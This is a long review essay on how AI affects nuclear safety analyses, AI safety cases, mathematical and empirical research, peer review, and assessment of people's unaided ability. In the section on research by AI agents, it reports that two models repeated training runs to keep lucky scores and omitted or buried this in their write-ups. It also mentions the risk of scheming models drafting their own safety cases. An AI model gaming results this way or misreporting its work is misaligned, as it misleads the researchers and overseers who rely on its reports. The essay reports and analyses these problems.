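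The study, published in February 2026, used a pre-release Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter gave a general description of the plant, a real test facility with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside, and an overview of the safety case. Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter considered it an acceptable first draft and estimated that the tool would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand.

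The report later calls the time saving "demonstrated", but nobody measured it. The reviewers estimated it without having finished the document either from the draft or from scratch. The chapter was also mostly description, so the study provides little evidence of how well the tool would analyse hazards.

The reviewers found many faults. The draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It listed a power of 600 megawatts for a facility designed to host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It contained leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between AI agents. Some important figures were missing because the design documents didn't contain them yet, or because the tool couldn't read tables.

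The tool used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models did better when the researchers tested them on one section. The researchers scored each model from 1 to 5 on factual correctness, technical detail, completeness and citation. GPT-4o averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5. GPT-4o also gave the containment building's permitted leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres a second, while the other two models gave the correct figure of 5,500.

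One passage that helped Claude earn full marks appears to contradict itself. It describes a reactor protection system with "2-out-of-4" voting, in which the reactor shuts down if any two of four channels detect a problem, but then refers to "three independent and isolated channels". There may be an innocent explanation, such as a fourth channel somewhere else or a provisional figure in the design documents. But an engineer who understood the system would want to know where the fourth channel was, and the evaluators don't raise the question in their report.

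Sinha Roy and colleagues mention as an advantage that the team that generated the draft included no nuclear safety specialists. This is useful to someone who needs a document, but it matters to an inspector applying FP.4 because people who don't understand reactor safety can now produce an acceptable first draft. The safety analysts who finish the document may still understand the plant well. The study didn't test whether they would understand it better or worse if they wrote the chapter themselves.

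### The measured quality of AI-written analyses

Most studies of AI-written hazard analyses are old by the standards of the field. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified (commands that could cause an accident if given at the wrong time or not given at all). In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and judged 19% to 37% of their scenarios valid.

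In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two kinds of hazard analysis based on how the parts of a system interact. Both models produced a lot of information quickly, but their analyses did not cover the system as a whole or follow up on earlier answers.

These percentages measure different things. They also come from models at least a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do. Idaho's comparison, though small, shows how much difference a newer model can make. The older results are still a useful warning about particular weaknesses, such as treating each component separately.

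In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on AI-written safety arguments for NASA. Only eight described a study of whether the method worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it did.

Four of the works tested models on the notation for safety arguments, for example by asking how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know the notation without being able to construct a sound argument. Six tested whether a model could reproduce part of an argument, or a list of defeaters, that people had already written. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples were small academic ones, far simpler than a real safety case, and they came from papers published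 before the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen the answers.

Messick describes the same problem in a sight-reading test taken by a musician who had already practised the piece. A newer model would probably score higher on the same tests, but higher scores wouldn't make the tests any better.

Graydon and Lehman also object that the studies leave out the people who supervise the AI. Supervising is a different task from writing, and they say nobody knows how well people do it. They suspect automation may make the necessary thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip. They also suggest comparing AI with cheaper aids, such as giving engineers a checklist of common flaws in safety arguments.

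### The competence shadow

Siddique theorises that engineers who review an AI's hazard analysis fail to consider some hazards because the AI's version came first. Siddique calls these hazards the "competence shadow" and identifies four mechanisms behind it.

An AI's analysis influences which hazards engineers consider. For a robot that helps elderly people at home, the analysis might mostly cover mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list may never think about how someone with dementia would respond to a warning light.

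An AI-drafted list of hazards also draws engineers' attention to the items on it. Checking those items is a limited task with visible progress, while the search for missing ones has no clear end, so engineers spend most of their time checking. They may also come to doubt hazards that the AI didn't mention and drop some of them. Managers who see an AI produce a draft in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis.

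Siddique turns this into a formula for the share of hazards that someone finds. Let *h* be the share an engineer would find alone and *a* the share the AI finds. If the AI writes the analysis and one engineer reviews it, the result is:

share found = a + (1 − a) × framing × attention × confidence × time × h

Siddique assumes that the engineer would find 85% of the hazards alone and the AI 65%. Framing leaves 80% of the possible hazards within the engineer's view, 30% of the effort goes to looking for new ones, the engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI didn't make, and managers allow 60% of the usual time. Multiplying these together:

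0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

The engineer therefore finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed. The AI missed 35% of all hazards, so the engineer adds about 3 percentage points to the AI's 65%, for a total of 68%. Working alone, the engineer would have found 85%. Most of the shortfall arises because the engineer spends so little time looking for anything new.

Siddique compares this with three other ways of dividing the work. The engineers and the AI can analyse the system separately and then combine their findings. The engineers can do all the analysis and use the AI only for formatting and cross-references. Or an engineer can finish an analysis first and then ask the AI what is missing.

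| Arrangement | Formula for the share found | Siddique's result |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, one engineer reviews | a + (1 − a) × framing × attention × confidence × time × h | 68% |
| Three engineers and AI work separately | 1 − c × b − (1 − c) × (1 − h)³ × (1 − a) | 88% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | h × (1 − e × d) | 84% |
| Engineer first, AI looks for gaps | h + (1 − h) × accepted × (1 − anchoring) × a | 90% |

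In the formula for separate work, *c* (0.3) is how much everyone's blind spots overlap, and *b* (0.4) is the chance that a shared blind spot hides a hazard. For formatting, *e* (0.03) is the chance that real analysis gets mixed into the clerical work, and *d* (0.5) is the share of hazards this affects. In the engineer-first arrangement, the engineer accepts 70% of the AI's suggestions, and seeing the engineer's analysis makes the AI 30% less likely to find something new.

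Every number in these calculations is an assumption. Siddique chose values that seemed consistent with research on people's over-reliance on automated systems, and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The results are averages that follow from the chosen values, although Siddique calls them bounds. The formulas also count all hazards equally, even though missing a possible explosion is much worse than missing a slippery floor.

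Some of the comparisons support Siddique's argument less than they appear to. The 88% figure is for three engineers, but the 85% baseline is for one. The same formula gives 88% for three engineers without the AI, so the AI adds almost nothing. The 90% figure assumes that managers give the engineer as much time as before. If they cut that time by 15%, and the share the engineer finds falls by the same proportion, the total drops to 81%.

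In Siddique's formulas, whether an AI helps depends partly on how capable it is, which contradicts Siddique's claim that it depends on how people use the AI instead. With the assumed values, having an engineer review the AI's work is at least as good as the engineer working alone once the AI finds about 84% of the hazards. (The paper gives 74%, but its equation gives 84%.) If the AI found 95%, the review arrangement would also find 95%, compared with 92% when the engineer goes first.

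At that point the reviewing engineer would be adding less than half a percentage point. A regulator would receive a better hazard analysis than any engineer at the company could have written, but it would be almost no evidence that anyone there could have found the hazards. So even if letting the AI go first eventually becomes the best way to find hazards, regulators who care about understanding will have to look for evidence of it elsewhere.

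Siddique's formulas are best read as a list of things to measure. The mechanisms are plausible, and researchers could test them by assigning engineers to the different arrangements and counting what each group finds. Siddique calls for such studies.

### Safety cases for AI systems

AI developers have adopted safety cases as well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has published sketches of what they might contain. The researchers think this work uses the name from older industries but leaves out much of the method.

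Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case at the start of the design and keep revising it until the system is taken out of service. Most work on AI safety cases instead concerns a finished model about to go on sale, and bases the claim that the model is safe on tests that didn't find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in testing, when the main reason to trust an aircraft is the engineering decisions that went into it.

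They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They warn that such safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what the developer has already decided, as the Nimrod safety case did.

An AI developer could fairly reply that nobody understands large models as well as engineers understand jet engines, so tests may be the best evidence available. That makes it more important to be clear about what the tests show. If a model fails in all 200 attempts to help design a weapon, the developer learns something about how it behaves under those conditions. The developer may still be unable to explain the failures or predict whether another month of training would change them. A safety case that reports only the results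 would not show whether the developer could do either.

A developer that understood its model better could show it by writing down, before the next round of training, which dangerous abilities its researchers expect to improve and by how much, then comparing these predictions with the test results. A record of decisions made during development would also help show this understanding. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing how a model is trained to limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons.

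Greenblatt, cited by Feakins and colleagues, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development. Both sides seem to object to starting from the conclusion that the system is safe. One influential paper on AI safety cases suggests that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected this method. Asking a separate team to argue against deployment still seems worth trying when the developer stands to gain from a favourable conclusion.

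Developers could also have their own models write the safety cases, which raises a problem that nuclear operators don't have. If a model drafts the argument that it or a closely related model is safe, the developer is relying on the system whose reliability is in question. Bloomfield lists scheming and misalignment among the things that make AI harder to use than earlier automation, meaning that a model may secretly pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Someone at the company therefore has to be able to find flaws in the argument without the model's help.

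### Testing an organisation's understanding

Regulators can question a company's staff, much as an examiner does in an oral defence. ONR's inspectors already ask operators to explain why they chose a contractor, how they wrote the specification and how they judged the contractor's work. They could ask the same questions about an AI's work, and also ask about the plant, such as which safeguards would still work if it used a different solvent.

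Inspectors need to question more than one person, because an organisation's understanding is usually spread over many people and the engineer who wrote the safety case may be the only one who can defend it. ONR expects operators to identify posts where they depend on a single expert and to plan for that person's absence. It also describes the board as the ultimate intelligent customer, so an inspector might reasonably ask a director which hazard worries the company most and why. Questioning the control room staff is at least as important, because they will have to act on the analysis when something goes wrong.

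A company can also have its engineers analyse a system and list the hazards they find before they see what an AI has found. They then compare their list with the AI's. This directly measures what the engineers can find unaided, and the company still benefits from anything the AI adds.

The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose the engineers list 24 hazards and the AI lists 20, with 16 in common. The AI found 16 of the engineers' 24, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the hazards, there must be about 30:

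24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

Together they found 28, so about two are missing, and the engineers found about 80% of the total. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Bloomfield tried it on the defeaters from ChatGPT and Gemini and estimated a total of about 70 from a list of 40, but didn't regard the result as meaningful. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Models with similar training data tend to miss the same things, and so may engineers and models that have learned from the same textbooks. When that happens, the true number is higher than the estimate.

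Companies could also plant errors in a copy of a finished hazard analysis and have their engineers review it. The altered copy might size a relief valve in the wrong units, put the alarm and the emergency pump on the same power supply, and leave out a hazard. Deletions are especially important because, if Siddique is right, people reviewing an AI's work are worst at noticing what is missing.

If the engineers find 8 of 10 planted errors, they have probably also found about 80% of the real ones, provided the two kinds are equally hard to spot. So if they also found 4 real errors, there were probably about 5, and one remains. With only ten planted errors, the engineers' true detection rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If they find 80 of 100, spread over many documents, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The company should also count false alarms, as Peh and colleagues did in their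 test of people working with AI.

Reviewers who know that a document contains planted errors will read it more carefully than usual. A company could tell its engineers that some of the documents they review during the year will contain planted errors, without saying which. It would have to keep the altered copies away from the plant and reveal the errors as soon as each review ended. This method can only test whether reviewers notice problems that somebody has already thought of.

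## Research outputs and whether a sound result needs an author who understands it

Most people who rely on a research paper never meet its authors, whereas inspectors can question a nuclear operator's staff for as long as the plant runs. Readers have usually concluded from the paper alone that the result is right, that the authors understand it, and that the authors could do more work like it. When researchers had to work out every result themselves, if one of these conclusions was true, the others usually were too. Now that AI models can produce some of the results, each conclusion needs its own evidence.

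A referee, who advises a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper, mainly has to judge whether the result is right and worth knowing. A hiring committee wants to know what a candidate will do next, so it might forgive a mistake in an old paper if the candidate can explain and fix it. Among readers, an engineer who takes a formula from a paper needs it to be correct, while a student who wants to learn the method also needs a good explanation.

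*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. To some extent, reviewers have to assume that the authors understood their work well enough to check the rest.

### A result that anyone can check

The case that only the result matters is easiest to make in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous problem about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near a point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to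 the same place, however far apart.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that this is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that Alpöge found a counterexample with the company's Fable 5 model and announced it in a casual post on X. The map turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
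- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check the three points with school arithmetic. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, the third expression is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra.

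In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a proof assistant, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Their entry is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement, and other people published checks that day too.

The conjecture would be just as false if Alpöge had no idea where the map came from. A journal that demanded an explanation first would only have delayed a true result. The same argument applies to proofs that are too long for any referee to check by hand but that a proof assistant can check. Someone, though not necessarily the author, still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because the software can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

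### Understanding as a separate product

The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), agrees that the map is extremely quick to verify but says it looks like "a massive miracle". The map's determinant could have contained about 1,300 terms besides the constant, but they all cancel. Each of the three polynomials has at most 120 adjustable coefficients, so there was little reason to expect a solution. Someone can confirm the cancellation line by line without learning why it happens.

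Other mathematicians soon worked out a geometric explanation, and Tao wrote a version that relies on little specialist knowledge. The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. For example, x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so it is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which factor is kept separate from the other two. Multiplication therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to the same place.

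If x − 1 stands alone and someone changes the pair slightly, the roots 1, 2 and 3 hardly move, so the factor whose root is near 1 must still stand alone. Anyone who knows roughly which pair they started with can therefore recover the exact pair from the cubic. Multiplication can be undone near each pair but not overall, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

The pairs form a five-dimensional space, so Tao still had to cut it down to three dimensions so that the result was ordinary three-dimensional space. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of cut to try at the last step, and only one works. This is understanding in the sense of being able to predict what a change would do. Someone who had only verified the original map couldn't have made that prediction.

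The explanation is incomplete. Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why that cut works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients. Mathematicians took a day to confirm the result, and some were still trying to understand it long afterwards.

William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that understanding is what mathematicians are really producing. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, which caused a controversy. Thurston thought the critics mostly believed the theorem but still wanted a proof that people could understand.

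Thurston's other evidence came from his own career. As a young mathematician he proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years other people began leaving the field. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. But his papers were hard to follow, and he had assumed that people wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject and get credit for theorems of their own. In his next field he sent lecture notes to about 1,200 people and gave many talks, and mathematicians around the world ran seminars on the notes.

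That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that if AI models prove theorems faster than people can absorb them, a field could accumulate correct results while fewer people know what to do with them.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) warns that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. He was answering Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, so he had a personal interest in arguing that written proofs aren't everything. He also said he didn't want to weaken the standard of proof. Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, but thought it drew attention away from the reliability of published research.

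The two sides are easier to reconcile than they look. A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, but mathematicians can't do much with it until someone does. That person may be a reader rather than the author, and may use AI. Tao, for example, discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

### Fields where checking is expensive

Jaffe and Quinn also suggested that Thurston's analysis might suit other sciences better, because those sciences have weaker tools for establishing reliability. Checking whether a drug lowers blood pressure, for example, requires another trial. Readers who can't run one have looked for signs of care, including good writing.

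Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined how AI has affected that sign. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify AI help, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They left out papers from the main AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway.

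After researchers posted their first paper with signs of AI help, their output rose relative to that of similar researchers whose papers showed no such signs. The increase was 36% on arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mostly social science and law).

The researchers also scored how complex the writing was, using sentence length and syllables per word. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they did. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. An editor who doesn't know which papers had AI help therefore can't tell whether complex prose is a good sign or a bad one.

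The study doesn't show that AI caused all of this. People may start using AI when they are about to publish more anyway, and the method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily. Both measures of quality depend on referees, so if referees dislike prose that sounds like AI, part of the reversal could reflect their taste rather than weaker research. The data end in mid-2024, and current models write much better.

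Losing this sign has an advantage, because fluency in English had affected how research was judged without reflecting its quality, and AI reduces that effect. Output rose most among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, by 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on authors' reputations and universities, which could hurt many of the same people.

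### Research by AI agents

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do research on their own. In one, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for how slowly its own method trained. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

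Both models reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average through luck alone. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out what a reader most needed to know.

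A human author who had followed the work closely would know about the repeated runs and could tell a referee. In a field where checking takes a lot of work, an author's understanding is therefore part of the evidence that a result is right, though it adds nothing in the case of the Jacobian counterexample.

In the other experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a top conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

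These agents did all the engineering, didn't hide bad results, abandoned claims that failed their tests, and supplied code that reproduced every number, but their judgement was poor. One agent tried a few ways to detect a problem using signals inside a model, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

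Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had almost all the same problems, though newer models may do better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a separate test on the kinds of work Epoch AI does, reports average scores of 65% for the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

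The graders of the two papers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary referees have a few hours, and their decisions vary a lot. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. This variation rewards people who submit many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

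### AI-written submissions and reviews

Submissions in AI research have grown very quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. ICLR received about 20,000 for 2026 and, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026), 60,000 for 2027, more than in all its previous years combined.

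Other fields may be changing more slowly. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that 25% to 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by summer 2026, but finds that submissions to journals and conferences grew less dramatically.

It is harder to say how many submissions AI wrote. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) that the detector Pangram gave its maximum AI score to 28% of submissions to NeurIPS's track for position papers. But when NeurIPS had the detector examine medium-sized passages, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%. The trend is clearer, since the number of papers with such scores in another NeurIPS track rose more than tenfold in a year.

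Some authors evidently don't read what they submit. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations, found them in 50 of the 300 ICLR 2026 submissions it scanned. Three to five reviewers had already read each paper, and most had missed the problem. The rate among published papers seems to be much lower but is rising. A Columbia University study that 机器之心 cites found invented citations in about 4 of every 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and 57 of every 10,000 in early 2026.

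Reviewers use AI too. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* summarises a Nature report that AI had written about one in five reviews for ICLR 2026. That estimate came from Pangram's maker. The reviews drew suspicion because they were wordy and asked for unusual statistical analyses.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policies made almost no difference to scores or decisions, although reviews under the permissive one were 5.5% to 7% longer. Many reviewers ignored their policy, so this doesn't show that AI use has no effect. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least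 one use that it prohibited.

Conferences and archives have mostly responded by holding authors responsible for what they submit, though their rules catch only careless authors. ICLR uses detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and rejects one only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence of a violation. Since May 2026, arXiv's computer science section has banned all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contains clear proof that they didn't check a model's output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will.

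### What each remedy can support

Replication, in which someone else repeats a study with new data, is the best evidence that an empirical result is right. If another team repeated Fable 5's experiment once, the lucky gain would probably disappear. But a successful replication doesn't show whether the original authors understood why the method worked. Replication is also too expensive to do for 60,000 submissions.

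Sharing code and data takes much less work, but it only lets a referee confirm that the analysis produces the reported numbers. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment passed that test, but both papers failed because the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Logs of every run would be more useful than the final code alone, because they would show the kind of repeated attempts that Epoch AI found.

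The Journal of Econometrics asks authors to disclose which AI tool they used and what for, and to confirm that they reviewed the text and take full responsibility for it. Disclosure makes clear who is accountable, but NeurIPS decided that declarations weren't enough when so many submissions seemed to break its rules.

Interviews test understanding directly. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), chose ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review and asked to talk to their authors. Seven of these meetings eventually took place. In three, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported a claim in its abstract. In another three, they could explain the general idea but not the technical details.

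Only one paper's authors answered everything, and one of the paper's main conclusions was wrong. They admitted the error, and TMLR let them submit a corrected version. Understanding a paper doesn't guarantee that it is right, and the Jacobian map was right before anyone could explain it. But people who understand their paper can recognise a mistake and may be able to fix it.

These papers were all likely to be rejected, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the interviews for eight papers. At that rate, ICLR would need at least 150,000 hours to interview authors about all its submissions.

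*greCAPTCHA* (Shah, 2026) proposes a supervised, automated exam for authors. Software writes questions about each author's part of the paper, such as why they made a design choice that the paper doesn't explain, or when their method would fail. In a trial, 31 researchers answered questions on their own paper and on an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score from the own-paper group was higher than one from the unfamiliar-paper group about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions barely helped distinguish authors from non-authors, because people could find the answers in the paper. One participant had an AI model explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand, and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

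The exam isn't ready to be used for consequential decisions about authors. Even at its best setting, it could fail about one in five authors who understand their papers. At that rate, if 900 of 1,000 authors understood their papers, it would fail 180 of them, along with at most 100 who didn't. Co-authors also divide the work, so one person may be unable to answer questions about a colleague's part. In a message quoted in *AI-generated conference submissions* (Boom, 2026), Michael Shulman suggests a sensible standard for joint papers, that at least one author should understand each part. He argues that an AI model can't fill that role because it can't take responsibility.

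Limits on submissions mainly protect referees' time. TMLR introduced them in July 2026, after its submissions tripled in a year and single-author submissions increased thirteenfold. A researcher may submit two papers a year if all are single-author, or nine if all have nine authors. Active reviewers may submit twice as many. In the earlier example, limiting the person with 20 weak papers to two would reduce their chance of getting at least one accepted from 88% to 19%. But a limit can't show whether those two papers are right or whether their author understands them, and it also restricts honest people who produce a lot.

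| Remedy | Is the result right? | Do the authors understand it? | Can they do more such work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement is right | No evidence | No evidence |
| Replication | Strong evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Shared code and data | Some evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Disclosure of AI use | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
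| Author interview | Some evidence | Strong evidence | Some evidence |
| Submission limits | Indirect help, by freeing referees' time | No evidence | No evidence |

None of these remedies gives a hiring committee the kind of strong evidence about future work that publications used to provide. Thurston observed that people who prove an important theorem often go on to prove more, partly because a breakthrough usually involves a new way of thinking that they can use again. Someone who got the theorem from a model may not have learned that way of thinking. A long list of publications is also weaker evidence than it used to be if AI lets the same person write 36% to 60% more papers.

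A committee could give candidates an unexpected result in their field and a day to plan an experiment to explain it. It would learn more about their future work this way than by questioning them about their papers, as in a thesis defence.

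## Whether unaided understanding still matters when AI is always available

A university that supervises an exam assumes it is worth knowing what someone can do without AI. But many people can now use AI throughout the workday. If a person will always work with a model, a test of the person alone may measure something that hardly matters.

Much of this dispute is about values, but part of it is about facts. Supporters of unaided tests predict that, among people using the same AI, those who know more without it will catch more of its mistakes and produce better work. An unaided exam would then still help an employer predict the quality of someone's assisted work. Opponents predict that such an exam won't help much, because the model supplies the knowledge and people need other skills, such as giving it the relevant information. If they are right, evaluators should test those skills instead.

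### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured the same people's ability alone and with AI. They reanalysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone, then more with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, assigned at random. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama alone 39%. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points, and Llama raised them by 16.

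After adjusting for question difficulty, the researchers found a correlation of 0.34 between ability alone and ability with AI. But three questions are a very short test. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64. Of two people picked at random, the one who is better alone is also better with AI about 61% of the time if the true correlation is 0.34, and about 72% if it is 0.64, compared with 50% for guessing.

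People's ability to answer questions alone also made less difference when they had AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's model, one more unit of that ability would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly to 73% for someone working alone, but only to 61% for someone using AI.

Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that stronger people are harder to mislead, which supporters of unaided tests would also expect. They estimated that people who would have been right alone ended up wrong with GPT-4o about 15% of the time, whether they were in the top, middle or bottom third of ability. With Llama, the rate was 20% to 22%. These figures come from a fitted statistical model, not from watching people change their answers. Most of the harm with GPT-4o also occurred on questions that it could answer correctly by itself, so the 15% is a poor measure of how well people catch AI errors.

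Other skills seemed to help. Riedl and Weidmann had a language model score people's prompts for signs that they had thought about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People with higher scores did better with AI but not detectably better alone. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.22 between these scores and the part of assisted ability that unaided ability didn't explain. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clear prompt may get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking.

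Current models would get nearly all of these questions right, so people using them would score about the same, and an unaided test would have hardly any differences to predict. The results are therefore most relevant to work that models still do imperfectly.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom had GPT-4. On a task the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer than those without it.

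Most consultants without AI solved the task, and the researchers had assigned AI at random, so many of those who went wrong with GPT-4 could presumably have solved it alone. They had the knowledge but didn't use it to overrule the model. Newer models could probably do this task, so the 19-point gap may no longer hold. But people could still make the same mistake on tasks that are too hard for a model, and they often can't tell which tasks those are.

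A reanalysis by Riedl and Weidmann shows people following bad advice in a different experiment, from 2021. It used small programs trained for each task rather than chatbots, and showed people the program's answer and reasons before they gave their own. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people did 25 points better with advice than without it when the program was right, and 14 points worse when it was wrong. It was right on 65% of the questions, so on average they gained:

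0.65 × 25 − 0.35 × 14 = 11 points

If people relied in the same way on advice from a program that was right 95% of the time, they would gain 23 points without getting any better at spotting errors.

An experiment with radiologists provides better evidence that expertise helps. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports how 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists still gave the correct rating 46% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, both groups were correct about 80% of the time. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of a particular model. But the groups were small, and even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad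 suggestion.

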